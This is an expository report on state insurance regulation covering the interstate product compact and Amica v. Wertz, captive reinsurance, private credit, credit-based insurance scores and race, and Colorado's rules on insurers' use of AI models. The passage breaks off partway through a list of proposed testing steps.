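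In *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020), the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously held that the legislature could not authorize the compact's commission to override a state statute. Colorado's constitution gives the power to make law to the legislature, which can set a framework and leave an agency to fill in the details. The court had earlier upheld detailed regulations for bars on that basis, but it had struck down a law that let the head of a jail decide what counted as contraband, and therefore what was a crime. It had also held that an agency's rules must fit within the statutes. The commission's rule did not, because it doubled the suicide exclusion period fixed by statute.

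Amica pointed out that Colorado could have opted out. The court replied that a chance to reject a rule afterwards does not excuse an improper grant of power, especially as an opt-out affects only later policies and a standard might take effect while the legislature was not in session. Colorado's insurance commissioner sat on the commission and might have voted for the standard, but that did not help Amica, because a commissioner who wanted to change a statute had to ask the legislature.

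The NAIC (2018) had supported Amica in the case, arguing that Colorado's one-year limit was still good law because it continued to govern policies that insurers filed with the state. The court answered that the statute covered "any life insurance policy" from a company doing business in Colorado, regardless of how the company had obtained approval.

Amica's broadest argument was that interstate agencies have powers that ordinary state agencies lack. The court found that every case the company cited involved a compact Congress had approved. Such approval can turn a compact into federal law, which overrides state law. The court said that because Congress had not approved this compact, the commission could have no more power over Colorado's statutes than a Colorado agency.

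The decision covered only conflicts between the commission's standards and Colorado statutes, and it left the rest of the compact in place. Wertz and Amica later settled on undisclosed terms, so the appeals court never issued its own decision. Timothy Garvey, a lawyer for a group of Colorado trial lawyers that had backed Wertz, told Folker (2020), in *Supreme Court Issues Life Insurance Opinion*, that the justices could easily have avoided upsetting a contract among more than forty states over a "relatively minor and obscure rule", and that he was proud they had not done so.

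The conflict was a predictable result of the compact's design. The compact requires the commission's standards for long-term care insurance to protect customers at least as well as the NAIC's 2001 model rules, but it sets no comparable minimum for life insurance. Two-thirds of the members could therefore approve a life insurance standard weaker than the law in an unusually protective state, and that state would have to opt out to demand more of policies filed with the commission.

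### How the compact responded

The commission first responded by looking for approval from Congress. In 2020 an outside review pointed it to a 2006 federal law. Congress has authority over the District of Columbia, and the law authorised the District to join the insurance compact and delegate the necessary powers to its commission. In 2022 the commission formally adopted the position that Congress, by passing this law, had implicitly consented to the whole compact. It relied mainly on *Cuyler v. Adams*, a 1981 U.S. Supreme Court decision holding that an agreement between states becomes federal law if Congress has authorised it and its subject is suitable for federal legislation.

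On this view, the commission's standards would override conflicting state statutes, regardless of what a state's constitution said about delegation. The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL, 2022) endorsed this view, even though it implied that the standards could override laws that NCOIL's own members had passed.

The argument is reasonable but far from certain to succeed. The 2006 law shows that Congress knew about the compact and was content for the District to join, but not that Congress meant to displace Colorado's insurance laws, and a position statement does not bind courts. The argument is also ironic, because the commission was defending the compact as federal law, while the Insurance Compact's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Congressional Consent Position Statement* describes it as the states' alternative to federal preemption. The compact's drafters had not sought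 approval from Congress because they thought the McCarran-Ferguson Act made that unnecessary.

The second, more practical response came in December 2022, when the commission amended 22 life insurance standards to remove the conflict. The Insurance Compact's *Individual Term Life Insurance Policy Standards* (2022) now allow a suicide exclusion of up to two years "or any shorter period" that state law requires. From October 2023 the change applied to every new sale of a commission-approved policy, including policies approved before the amendment. If Fisher had bought his policy under the new standard, the exclusion would have ended before he died.

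The Insurance Compact's *Briefing Sheet on Draft Amendments to Address Colorado Statutory Conflict* (2022) counted two states besides Colorado with a different limit, one a member of the compact and one outside it. The commission postponed other conflicts between its standards and state laws until it had a more deliberate process for handling them. It also planned to give states more ways to opt out of a standard. Each such exception makes the compact safer from legal challenge but gives insurers another state difference to track.

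### Where the two devices stopped

Reciprocal licensing avoided the problem the compact ran into in Colorado. Each legislature changed its own state's licensing law, and out-of-state agents benefited. Under the compact, each legislature voted once and then let a commission write rules that could override existing statutes. The compact produced much more uniformity, but it raised the same objection that Schwarcz makes to state codes that automatically adopt the NAIC's revised manuals.

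California, Florida and New York, three of the largest states, missed the 2002 certification and remain outside the compact. Pennsylvania, the fourth large hold-out on licensing, has joined it. A likely reason the other three have held out is that their markets are too big for insurers and agents to ignore, so they can keep their own rules without losing much business. New York also went without accreditation for sixteen years. Its legislature had a bill to join the compact in the 2023–24 session, but the state was still not a member at the end of 2025.

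The compact has also made the most progress where states had the least reason to differ. It standardises the content of policies, while each state continues to supervise how insurers market, sell and administer them. Its published figures on filings and approval times are good evidence that insurers save work, but not that customers pay less or get better policies. Comparing compact policies with those sold under state rules in California, Florida and New York would be a reasonable way to start investigating that.

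## Reinsurance moved to lenient jurisdictions

The product compact standardised the policies that insurers sell to the public. Insurers also make reinsurance contracts with one another, which let a company move its obligations to a jurisdiction with easier rules without changing anything its customers see. This is regulatory arbitrage, moving a business or transaction to the most lenient jurisdiction while its effects fall elsewhere. Life insurers began doing it on a large scale after 2002, when nearly every state already had the common solvency laws that accreditation required.

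### Reserves, reinsurance and captives

A life insurer collects premiums and may pay the claims decades later. Its reserve is the amount regulators require it to record as a debt for those claims, and it needs assets to match. The higher the required reserve, the less capital the company can report.

An insurer can reduce its reserve by buying reinsurance. It pays a reinsurer a premium and cedes, or passes on, the claims on some of its policies. If the reinsurer puts up acceptable backing, the insurer can take the matching reserve off its books, though it still owes its customers everything if the reinsurer fails. A captive is a reinsurer that belongs to the same corporate group as the insurer, so using one generally keeps the risk inside the group instead of passing it to outsiders, as ordinary reinsurance does.

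Two rule changes made captives attractive to life insurers, as Koijen and Yogo (2016) explain in *Shadow Insurance*. In 2000 the NAIC adopted a model regulation, Regulation XXX, that required much higher reserves on new term life policies, which pay out only if the customer dies within a set period. A 2003 guideline did the same for some permanent policies with guarantees. General accounting rules, which most American companies use for their public accounts, required much lower reserves.

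In 2002, South Carolina let life insurers set up captives whose main purpose was to reduce reserves. Other states wanted the jobs and tax revenue, and twenty-six eventually had some version of the law. Vermont required captives to hold only $250,000 of capital. It also let them count as assets letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay up to a stated sum on demand. Captives did not have to meet the risk-based capital rules, and their accounts were confidential even from regulators in other states.

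### Following one block of policies

Koijen and Yogo give an example, restated here in millions. An insurer in a strict state has $10 million in bonds and no debts. It sells term life policies for $100 million. General accounting rules would put the reserve at $90 million, but the strict state requires $110 million. The insurer now has $110 million of assets and $110 million of debt, so its capital has fallen to zero.

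The insurer cedes all the policies to its captive in a lenient state and gives it the $100 million. The captive puts $90 million of bonds into a trust for the insurer's benefit and gets a letter of credit for up to $20 million. The strict state accepts both as backing for the full $110 million reserve, so the insurer can remove all of it. The lenient state lets the captive use general accounting rules, so the captive records a debt of only $90 million and has $10 million to spare.

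| | Insurer before ceding | Insurer after ceding | Captive after ceding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds and cash | $110m | $10m | $100m |
| Reserve recorded | $110m | none | $90m |
| Reported capital | $0 | $10m | $10m |

The group has the same policies and the same $110 million of assets as before, but its two companies now report a combined $20 million of capital. The captive can pay its spare $10 million to the parent company as a dividend. That would leave the two companies with $100 million to cover claims for which the strict state required $110 million.

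The letter of credit covers the missing assets, but its usefulness depends on its terms. If the parent has guaranteed it, the group will have to repay the bank whatever it pays out, and by then the group may be short of money.

### How much business moved

Koijen and Yogo measured the practice using the reinsurance contracts that American life insurers listed in their annual filings to the NAIC from 2002 to 2012. They counted a reinsurer as a shadow reinsurer if it belonged to the insurer's own group, was exempt from the reporting and capital rules for ordinary insurers, and had no rating from A.M. Best, which grades insurers' ability to pay claims.

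In 2002 life insurers had ceded $11 billion of liabilities to shadow reinsurers, and ten years later the figure was $364 billion. In the 2012 sample, 78 of the 521 insurers used shadow reinsurers, and these 78 had 48 per cent of the market. They ceded 25 cents of every dollar they insured to shadow reinsurers, up from 2 cents in 2002. Reinsurance with unrelated companies peaked at $287 billion in 2006 and then stayed almost flat.

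Insurance groups moved their internal reinsurance to places with easier rules. Between 2002 and 2012, the share in South Carolina and Vermont rose from almost zero to 19 per cent, and the share in Bermuda, Barbados and the Cayman Islands, which also offered tax advantages, rose from 9 to 46 per cent. By 2012, MetLife's main New York company had ceded a net $39.1 billion, nearly three times its capital, although the group as a whole had ceded only $5.7 billion to outsiders.

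### New York's investigation

In June 2013 New York's Department of Financial Services published the results of a nearly year-long investigation of 80 insurers based in the state. It found that 17 of them had shifted $48 billion of claims to affiliates with lower reserve and collateral requirements, according to AP's *New York faults 17 life insurers for shifting risk* (2013). The department said that these captives let parent companies divert reserves to other purposes and artificially boosted the capital they reported, according to Insurance Journal's *N.Y. Says Life Insurers’ Use of ‘Shadow Insurance’ Could Hurt Policyholders* (2013).

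Unlike outside researchers, the investigators could read captives' confidential accounts. Some captives relied on letters of credit that the parent company had guaranteed, and others relied only on the parent's promise to pay. FA Magazine's *New York Faults $48 Billion Insured in Regulatory Race to Bottom* reported that Benjamin Lawsky, who ran the department, called on other regulators to stop approving such deals while they investigated past ones.

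The industry replied that the reserves in question were redundant and that regulators watched captives closely (Dankwa 2013, *Captive Industry Defends Life Reinsurance Deals*). In its view, Regulation XXX forced companies to hold far more than they would ever pay in claims, and captives only removed the excess. Captive International's *Much ado about captive life reinsurance* (2015) added that New York had approved many of the deals it was now condemning. The department's report cited no case in which a policyholder's claim had gone unpaid.

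The industry's argument has some merit. Koijen and Yogo agree that reserves under general accounting rules were closer to the expected cost of claims. They also estimate that, without captives, the average company using them would have charged about 10 per cent more for life insurance in 2012, and the industry would have sold $6.8 billion less cover, a drop of 7 per cent.

But excessive life insurance reserves cannot explain all the reinsurance that moved. The new reserve rules did not apply to annuities, yet annuity reinsurance within insurance groups grew from $91 billion in 2007 to $197 billion in 2012. The growth began with the financial crisis, when volatile markets raised the reserves required for some annuities. Insurers may have used affiliates to avoid reporting the increase in reserves.

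### Estimating the added risk

Because captives' accounts were secret, Koijen and Yogo had to make assumptions about them. They supposed that captives had no capital when measured by the strict state's rules, and that the policies insurers ceded were as risky as the ones they kept. They then put the ceded liabilities back on the insurer's books:

adjusted capital ratio = reported capital ratio × retained liabilities ÷ (retained liabilities + ceded liabilities)

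An insurer that reports 208 per cent of the capital it needs, and has ceded $34 for every $100 of liabilities it kept, has an adjusted ratio of 208 × 100 ÷ 134, or about 155 per cent. This drop matches the average the economists found among companies using shadow insurance in 2012. If ratings had reflected the adjusted ratios, the average company would have fallen three notches, from A to B+, and its chance of defaulting within ten years would have been 3 per cent, 3.5 times what its actual rating implied.

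The industry's expected loss rose from $4.9 billion to $14.4 billion, about a quarter of what state guaranty funds could raise over ten years. Insurers that had never used a captive would have had to pay part of any loss through those funds. State taxpayers would have paid some too, since insurers can deduct those payments from their taxes.

The best public evidence for the assumption about capital came from Iowa, which released the accounts of eight captives. Under the stricter rules, six had significantly negative capital, and the eight together were $2.7 billion short in 2014. But if the strict reserves were excessive, a sound captive could also look short by that measure. Koijen and Yogo acknowledge they cannot tell whether captives offset inefficient rules or made insurers more likely to fail. Their figures are best read as the cost of shadow insurance, assuming the strict reserves were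 about right.

### How the states closed part of the gap

New York asked other states to join a moratorium on captives, but the NAIC said its members had not embraced the idea, according to Duane Morris' *Insurance Regulatory Update*. The states chose instead to regulate the backing for captive deals. The NAIC adopted Actuarial Guideline 48 in December 2014, and it applied to new captive deals for the affected life policies from 2015.

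The guideline divides the backing for a reserve into two parts. If its actuarial method finds that the policies in the earlier example need $95 million of solid assets, cash and high-quality securities must cover that amount. The group can back the remaining $15 million of the $110 million reserve with a letter of credit or another asset that the insurer's home state accepts. If the solid assets fall short, the insurer's actuary must qualify the annual opinion on its reserves, and regulators in other states can see that opinion. Because the test applies to the insurer that cedes the policies, moving the captive to a more lenient state no longer helps.

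The other change, principle-based reserving, gave insurers less reason to use captives. It replaces a fixed formula with calculations based on a company's own experience and a range of economic scenarios, subject to safety margins and minimums. Insurers could use it from 2017 and generally had to use it for new life policies from 2020. New York's regulators had objected that it would cut reserves dramatically. Many other states supported it partly because it would lower reserves, accepting the industry's claim that the old formula set them too high.

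These reforms applied to new life policies of the kinds that had caused the trouble. Captive deals from before 2015 could continue under their old terms, and Guideline 48 did not cover annuities, which became the centre of the next dispute.

### Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and private credit

Regulators are concerned about the billions of dollars of business that American insurers have reinsured in Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and elsewhere, Hilton reports in *Regulators set to tackle reinsurance concerns after comment period*. The reinsurers include both affiliates and separate companies. Berry (2026), in *Is private credit a $2 trillion-dollar insurance timebomb?*, describes worries that states cannot see enough of what backs these policies to know whether insurers have set aside enough for claims.

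Private-equity ownership of life insurers has also grown. Tam, Curtiss and Zayac (2025), in *Roundup of NAIC Private Equity Developments*, report that the NAIC counted 117 such insurers at the end of 2020, with $487 billion in assets. InsuranceNewsNet's *Private equity stake in life insurers draws new round of critical reports* put the total two years later at 137, with $533.7 billion, or 6.5 per cent of the industry's assets.

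An investment firm has good reason to own a life insurer because annuity customers hand over savings they will not need back for years, and the firm can invest the money in loans it arranges itself. These loans, known as private credit, are negotiated directly with borrowers. They often pay more than public bonds, but they are harder to value and to sell quickly. The group can also hold less capital against the annuities if an offshore reinsurer takes them on under easier rules.

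Estimates of how much private credit insurers hold depend on the definition. Life and annuity insurers hold about $1 trillion of it among roughly $6 trillion of investments, according to A.M. Best figures in Capstone's *Insurers’ Increasing Exposure to Private Credit Attracts Regulators’ Scrutiny*. Of this, $419 billion carries private ratings, which the rating firm does not publish. The NAIC estimates that private credit makes up about 13 per cent of all insurers' investments and that the newer forms that worry regulators make up less than 6 per cent, according to Beinsure's *NAIC tightens oversight of private credit and insurer investments* (2026). The rest includes ordinary private loans to companies, which life insurers have long made.

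In 2025 the NAIC adopted Actuarial Guideline 55, which makes insurers test whether the assets behind large blocks of reinsured business would be enough to pay the claims. According to Debevoise's *NAIC 2026 Summer National Meeting* (2026), reviewers of the first results found that the total assets held tended to fall more in deals with unauthorized reinsurers, which are outside the states' ordinary reporting and capital rules, than in other deals. The reviewers worried about what would happen if an insurer had to take the business back. In the earlier example, the insurer would again need a $110 million reserve but might recover only $90 million of bonds, just when its reinsurer was in trouble.

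Regulators thought this risk was urgent and began considering tighter capital requirements. By October 2026 the Cayman reinsurance industry was urging them to reconsider (Kent 2026, *Cayman reinsurers challenge NAIC over proposed capital rules*).

### Senator Warren and the NAIC

The dispute reached Congress through two insurers controlled by the financier Mark Walter, Delaware Life and Clear Spring Life and Annuity. Delaware Life had told regulators that about 3 per cent of its investments, or $1.4 billion, were with related parties. After federal prosecutors subpoenaed the company, an internal review raised the figure to more than $17 billion, or over 39 per cent, according to *Warren presses insurance regulators for answers on private credit ties* (Sellers, 2026). Insurers may make such investments but must disclose them, because a group that lends to itself can hide a concentration of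 risk. The authorities have not accused Walter of wrongdoing, and his holding company says nobody has been harmed.

On September 11, 2026, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the NAIC to ask whether it was checking if other insurers had done the same, and whether the industry needed stronger federal or state "guardrails". Claims Journal's *Warren Presses Insurance Watchdogs for Answers Amid Walter Probe* (2026) described the wider complaint about state regulation, which is that insurers can choose the most accommodating state and officials may bend rules to attract companies and their taxes.

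The NAIC replied on September 24 that its reforms showed a system "adapting prudential standards as markets evolve" and that there was no gap in oversight for the federal government to fill. It cited a stricter definition of a bond, in force since January 2025, and its new ability to challenge private ratings. From the end of 2026, insurers will also report private investments in more detail, according to the NAIC's *Oversight of Complex Investments*. The association had given another senator, Sherrod Brown, much the same answer four years earlier, as ThinkAdvisor's *NAIC Rejects Need for Federal Help With Private Equity-Owned Life Insurers* (2022) reported.

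The NAIC's list is evidence that states can update their rules, but it is a weaker answer to the Delaware case, where the problem was supervision. The disclosure rule already existed, and the error emerged only after federal subpoenas. The NAIC referred questions about the two insurers to Delaware's regulator and said it knew of no private company failing to disclose such investments properly, according to Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026). That statement is hard to reconcile with the two insurers' own corrections, unless the NAIC meant other companies.

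Marc Rowan, the head of the investment firm Apollo, also criticised Delaware for missing the error and warned that states might loosen solvency rules to attract insurers. Apollo did as much as any firm to bring private credit into life insurance, and it has a rival annuity business to protect. Still, one of the industry's most successful companies sees arbitrage between states as a threat.

The states have faced less federal pressure than they did in the early 1990s. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed offshore reserves with state commissioners in May 2026, but called the administration "a strong supporter of the state-based system" in remarks published by the NAIC.

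### Whether a decision about a person can move

Life insurers could move their reserves because a reinsurance contract is between two companies. The customer keeps the same policy from the same insurer, so has no reason to notice. The strict state also allowed the move by accepting the captive's backing in place of a full reserve. The captive's state gained jobs and taxes and had little reason to be careful, since the losses from a failure would fall mainly on other states. Secrecy made it hard for those states to object.

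A decision about a resident is harder to move to a lenient jurisdiction. The nurse in Milwaukee wanted to insure a house in Wisconsin, so Wisconsin's insurance law applies to the refusal, even if the insurer is based in Delaware, bought the underwriting program from a Texas company and runs it on a computer in Virginia. The insurer can avoid Wisconsin's rules by not selling there, but it would lose those customers.

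Lending shows how this protection can disappear. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal banking law let a national bank in Nebraska charge credit card customers in Minnesota the interest that Nebraska allowed, even though Minnesota's limit was lower. South Dakota soon removed its own limits, and Citibank moved its card business there. A federal AI law that let companies follow only their home state's rules would invite the same response.

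Some of the work behind a decision can move to another state even without such a law. A developer can test its program and keep the records where the customer's regulator may have no power to demand them. If Wisconsin accepted another state's approval of the program without checking what that approval required, it would repeat the mistake strict states made with captives. Guideline 48 suggests putting the duty on the company that deals with the resident. Wisconsin could require the insurer itself to produce the test results, wherever the developer was.

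## Credit scores in car and home insurance

A state can usually control how insurers price car and home insurance for its residents. Since the 1990s, states have made different choices about the use of credit-based insurance scores in pricing. A statistical model computes these scores from a person's credit report to predict insurance claims. This is probably the longest-running case of states applying different rules to a statistical model used in consequential decisions.

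### From a credit report to a premium

Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, introduced the first modern insurance score for homes in 1993 and one for cars in 1995. By 2007 the fifteen largest car insurers all used such scores, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a study Congress ordered.

To build a score, a developer takes a large set of past policies and matches each customer's credit report from a certain date with the claims that followed. The developer then uses a model to find which items in the reports went with higher claims. Typical items are late payments, bankruptcies, debts close to the credit limit, recent applications for credit and the age of the oldest account.

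Many models predict the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums collected. Premiums already reflect factors such as age and driving record. If people with heavily used credit cards still have a high loss ratio, their credit reports help predict claims even after accounting for those factors.

Suppose two Milwaukee drivers have the same age, car, address and clean record, and an insurer would charge each $1,000 a year before considering credit scores. One driver's score is in the best tenth, so the insurer multiplies the $1,000 by 0.80 and charges $800. The other's is in the worst tenth, so the insurer multiplies by 1.36 and charges $1,360. These figures are invented, but the ratio of the two premiums, 1.7, matches the difference in claims costs that the Federal Trade Commission found for damage to other people's property. If Wisconsin banned the use of credit scores, an insurer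 with equal numbers of both kinds of driver would have to charge everyone $1,080 to collect the same total.

Actual formulas are longer. One that Allstate filed for home insurance in Oklahoma in 2025 has 97 steps. In *Pricing Protection*, Blonz, Hossain and colleagues (2026) used it to price a policy for a 54-year-old with no past claims and a 1,500-square-foot house built in 1995. The premium was $5,775 a year with the best score they tested and $9,334, or 62 per cent more, with the worst. A customer with no score would pay $7,504.

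Competition makes it hard for an insurer to stop using credit scores on its own. In the early 1990s Progressive used better predictions to find safe drivers whom its rivals were overcharging, and offered them lower prices. An insurer that ignored credit while its rivals used it would tend to lose customers with good scores and attract those with bad ones.

It also gives insurers a reason to keep their models secret. Some states require them to publish the models. Insurers told the Federal Trade Commission that most companies use different models in those states, so that rivals cannot copy the ones they use elsewhere.

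### How the states responded

Most states adopted limits drafted by NCOIL, the state legislators' association. NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2002) bars insurers from refusing a policy, cancelling it or raising its price solely because of credit information. Insurers must tell applicants that they will use credit information, explain any adverse decision based on it, and recalculate the price if the credit report is wrong. They must also file their models with the state. The industry backed the act, and Insurance Journal's *Model Credit Bill Scores Big* (2003) described it as a middle course between a ban and almost unrestricted use.

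By June 2006, 27 states had adopted the act or something very similar, and only Pennsylvania and Vermont had done nothing. ALEC, a group that promotes free-market state laws, later put the number of adopters at 29 in its *Resolution Concerning the Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance*. NCOIL expanded the act's exceptions for people in extraordinary circumstances in 2009 and readopted it in November 2025.

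A few states went further:

| Rule | States |
|---|---|
| No credit scores in car insurance prices | Hawaii, by statute; California and Massachusetts, through their control of rates |
| No credit information in home insurance prices | California, Maryland and Massachusetts |
| Scores allowed, but the commissioner limits how far prices can differ because of them | Texas |

Lists of these states vary with the definition of a ban. The R Street Institute (2021), a free-market think tank, also included Michigan among the states that prohibit or limit scores in pricing. New Jersey once had an effective ban on scores in car insurance but had dropped it by 2007.

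Insurers' practices differ less between states than the number of states with rules would suggest. An insurer whose formula has 97 steps can easily comply with a rule against using credit as the sole basis for a price. Blonz and colleagues found that in nearly every state, homeowners in the bottom fifth of credit scores paid about 30 to 40 per cent more for each dollar of cover than those in the top fifth. The main exceptions were the three states that ban the use of credit in pricing home insurance.

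### Prediction and race

Two government studies examined whether credit scores predict claims and how they affect different racial groups. The first, ordered by the Texas legislature, was the Texas Department of Insurance's *Use of Credit Information by Insurers in Texas* (2004). It matched customers of six large insurers with race data from the state's public safety department and used surnames to identify Hispanic customers. It found that people with poor scores made more claims, and that Black and Hispanic customers tended to have worse scores than white customers. Black customers' average scores were roughly 10 to 35 per cent worse, depending on the insurer.

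A month later the department published a second analysis, which found that scores still improved the predictions after other risk factors were taken into account. Insurance Journal (2005) reported that Texas's commissioner, José Montemayor, told lawmakers scoring was "not unfairly discriminatory as defined in current law" because it did not use race and was not a precise indicator of it. Montemayor saw no legal basis for supporting a ban, but he advised legislators to phase scoring out if they chose to end it.

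The Federal Trade Commission studied car insurance policies from July 2000 to June 2001, using data from five insurers with 27 per cent of the national market. After adjusting for factors such as age and driving history, it found that customers in the lowest tenth of credit scores cost insurers 1.7 times as much in property damage claims as those in the highest tenth, because they made more claims of about the same size. The lowest tenth made 12 collision claims a year for every hundred cars, so most people who pay extra because of a low score would not claim in a given year.

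Most of the premiums in the data predated scoring, so the economists could not observe its effect on prices directly. They predicted each customer's claims with and without the score and assumed that prices would follow. On that basis, scores would lower premiums for 59 per cent of customers and raise them for 41 per cent. The median decrease was 13 per cent and the median increase 16 per cent. The effects also differed by race:

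| Group | Median customer's position among all scores | Change in predicted claims cost from using scores |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 23rd percentile | +10% |
| Hispanic | 32nd percentile | +4.2% |
| Asian | 52nd percentile | −4.9% |
| Non-Hispanic white | 54th percentile | −1.6% |

A score might predict claims only because it reveals a customer's race. To test this, the economists estimated the model again with race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income included, so that the score would not reflect average differences between those groups. The increase for African Americans fell from 10 to 8.9 per cent, and the increase for Hispanics from 4.2 to 3.5 per cent. Scores also separated higher from lower risks within each minority group. The Federal Trade Commission concluded that scores had little effect as a stand-in for race. It tried but failed to build a model that predicted claims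 equally well with smaller racial differences.

This rebuts the claim that credit scores are a proxy for race, but not the objection to the remaining 8.9 per cent, which African Americans would pay on average even if the model worked exactly as insurers say it does.

Neither study established why credit predicts claims. People who are careful with money may also drive carefully, or people with low scores may drive more miles or be unable to afford car maintenance. The Federal Trade Commission tested the maintenance theory by comparing cars of different ages, since new cars need little maintenance. Claims costs for people with the lowest scores were 1.81 times those for people with the highest scores among the oldest cars, and 1.68 times among the newest, so poor maintenance could explain only a small part of the difference.

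Consumer groups thought insurers should have to explain why credit scores predict claims before using them to set prices. Without that requirement, they argued, insurers could price by hair colour (Consumer Federation of America, 2007). Hair colour would be useful to insurers only if it predicted claims, and they had already priced by age and marital status for decades. But the groups' objection to basing prices on correlations that nobody can explain also applies to many newer models.

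### What comparing states could not show

The Federal Trade Commission tried twice to use the bans to test what happens without credit scores, treating California, Hawaii, Massachusetts and New Jersey as the states without scoring.

It first examined whether scores priced some people out of insurance. Few people admit to driving uninsured, so the economists counted claims by motorists hit by uninsured drivers. Between 1996 and 2003, these claims rose relative to other injury claims in states that allowed scores and fell slightly in the four that did not. This is consistent with scores pricing some people out, but most of the change came before 2000, when scores had probably not yet affected most people's premiums.

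The second comparison covered the plans that states run for drivers whom no insurer will accept voluntarily. More drivers relied on these plans in the four states without credit scoring, but that was already true before insurers began using scores, and the trends in both groups of states were nearly identical.

With only four states on one side of the comparison, any local change in insurance could distort the result. California and Massachusetts controlled insurance prices more closely than most states, and roads, traffic and accident law also differ from state to state. These differences make it hard to attribute a gap between Massachusetts and Texas to credit scores. A more reliable test would follow the same customers before and after one state changed its rule.

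### Washington's temporary ban

Washington State unintentionally provided that test. The Consumer Federation of America (2021) had collected car insurance quotes for safe drivers in 616 of the state's ZIP codes. Basic cover averaged less than $500 a year in 426 of those ZIP codes for drivers with excellent credit, but in none of the 616 for drivers with poor credit.

Mike Kreidler, Washington's insurance commissioner, asked the legislature to ban credit scoring in insurance. Mark Mullet, who chaired the relevant senate committee, offered to limit credit to half the total weight of the factors used to set a price, the Northwest News Network reported. Kreidler rejected the compromise, and the bill stalled.

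In March 2021 Kreidler issued an emergency rule instead, arguing that the pandemic and federal relief for borrowers had made credit reports unreliable. A judge let the rule take effect that June but struck it down in October, finding no justification for using emergency powers. Kreidler adopted it again through the ordinary procedure in early 2022, but it was on hold while insurers challenged it.

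In July 2022 another judge, Indu Thomas, found that Kreidler had followed the proper procedure and had credible information that credit scoring was discriminatory (Insurance Journal, *Judge Finds Washington Commissioner Exceeded Authority on Credit Score Ban*, 2022). She still ruled against him because a state statute specifically allowed insurers to use credit scores. Kreidler did not appeal (Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner, 2022).

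Blonz and colleagues used the episode to measure how a ban affects home insurance prices. They followed individual Washington mortgages from 2018 to early 2024 and recorded the insurance premium at each annual renewal. A policy renewed in May 2021 kept its credit-based price, while a similar one renewed in July could lose it. They compared each homeowner's premiums across years, so lasting differences in houses and past claims could not explain the result.

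Before the ban, premiums for people with different credit scores had moved in parallel. During the ban, premiums for people in the lowest fifth of scores fell by about $175 a year relative to the middle fifth, and premiums for those in the highest fifth rose by about $100. By October 2021 the ban had closed about 70 per cent of the price gap between people with high and low scores. By September 2022 the gap had returned to its old size. The economists found no change in how much cover people bought or in how many fell behind on their mortgages.

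This is the best evidence so far that a ban shifts costs from people with low scores to people with high ones, and that insurers cannot immediately recreate the gap with other data. However, the ban was in force for only about four months, and insurers had good reason to expect it would not last. They had little time to find substitutes for credit or stop selling to some customers. The study also left out car insurance, the subject of most earlier research.

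In the three states with long-standing bans, the gap between homeowners with very high and very low credit is less than half as large as elsewhere, and similar to Washington's during its ban. This suggests that insurers have not found a full replacement for credit scores in two decades, although those states' other rules may also have narrowed the gap.

### Why thirty years did not produce agreement

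People still dispute whether credit scores predict claims. In November 2026 Georgia's newly elected insurance commissioner, Keisha Waites, proposed banning the scores and said they had "nothing to do with" a customer's risk. The R Street Institute's *Incoming insurance commissioner endorses premium-raising reforms* (2026) replied by quoting the federal findings from 2007, which show that Waites is wrong on this point.

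But a state can accept that evidence and still ban credit scores, because the law on unfair discrimination can forbid insurers from using a factor no matter how well it predicts costs. Both Montemayor and the Washington court recognised that the decision to ban scores is one for legislators.

Insurers say that without scores, lower-risk customers subsidise higher-risk ones. The Consumer Federation of America (2023) argues that regulators have a special duty to keep car insurance affordable because every state except New Hampshire requires drivers to buy it. Critics add that a careful driver can have bad credit because of an illness or a lost job. In the Milwaukee example, a ban would shift an estimated $280 a year from one safe driver to another, and deciding which of them should have the money is a value judgment.

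Even explaining why credit scores predict claims might not settle the argument over their use. Blonz and colleagues think homeowners with low scores may claim more often because they have no savings to pay for repairs themselves. An insurer would regard those claims as a real cost that the price should reflect, while a critic would say the insurer was charging people more for being short of money.

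Supporters of a ban might reconsider if evidence showed that insurers responded by avoiding poorer neighbourhoods, and opponents might if other data proved nearly as accurate as credit scores. States have had decades to investigate both questions but have rarely collected the necessary data. The federal study relied on policy records that insurers had first supplied for research funded by their own trade associations. The Washington study appeared more than three years after the ban had failed.

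The states' continuing disagreement over credit scores does less harm to other states than lenient rules for captives did. Car and home insurers set their prices state by state, so the cost of Massachusetts's ban on credit scores falls mainly on customers there with good credit.

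## State rules for insurers' use of AI

The states that banned credit scores in insurance were each regulating one factor. Newer underwriting and pricing programs can use hundreds, including aerial photographs of roofs and customers' shopping habits, which are too many for a legislature to rule on one at a time. In 2021 Colorado adopted a general rule instead, SB 21-169, which lets insurers use outside data and predictive models as long as the results do not unfairly discriminate. About half the states have since told insurers to supervise their models in similar ways. Colorado's more ambitious idea, a numerical test for racial disparity, has stalled.

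### Colorado's statute

Colorado's statute covers discrimination by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, and gender identity or expression. An insurer breaks the law if its model produces disproportionately bad outcomes for a protected group and the gap is bigger than differences in losses and costs can reasonably explain. In 2005, Texas's commissioner applied a standard to credit scores that was easier for insurers to meet, requiring only that the scores predict claims and not use race. In Colorado, a model that predicts claims well can still be unlawful if it leads an insurer to charge a group more than that group's extra claims justify.

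Colorado's legislature left the details to the state's Division of Insurance, which began with life insurers. The division's first regulation took effect in November 2023 and covers external consumer data, meaning data that insurers use to "supplement or supplant traditional underwriting factors" or to infer how a customer lives, according to JD Supra. Life insurers that use such data must have a risk management system overseen by their directors. They must also keep an inventory of their data and models, set rules for choosing vendors, test for unfair discrimination and report to the division every year. In October 2025 Colorado extended these duties to insurers of private cars and to health benefit plans. The state's general law on consequential AI decisions is a separate statute.

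### A test for racial disparity

The regulation did not explain how insurers should test. In September 2023 the division released a draft that did, and gave the public until October 26 to comment, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). The draft, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, would have taken a life insurer through four steps:

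1. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity.
2. Compare the approval rates of Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with those of white applicants.
3. Compare premiums per $1,000 of cover in the same way, after allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use.
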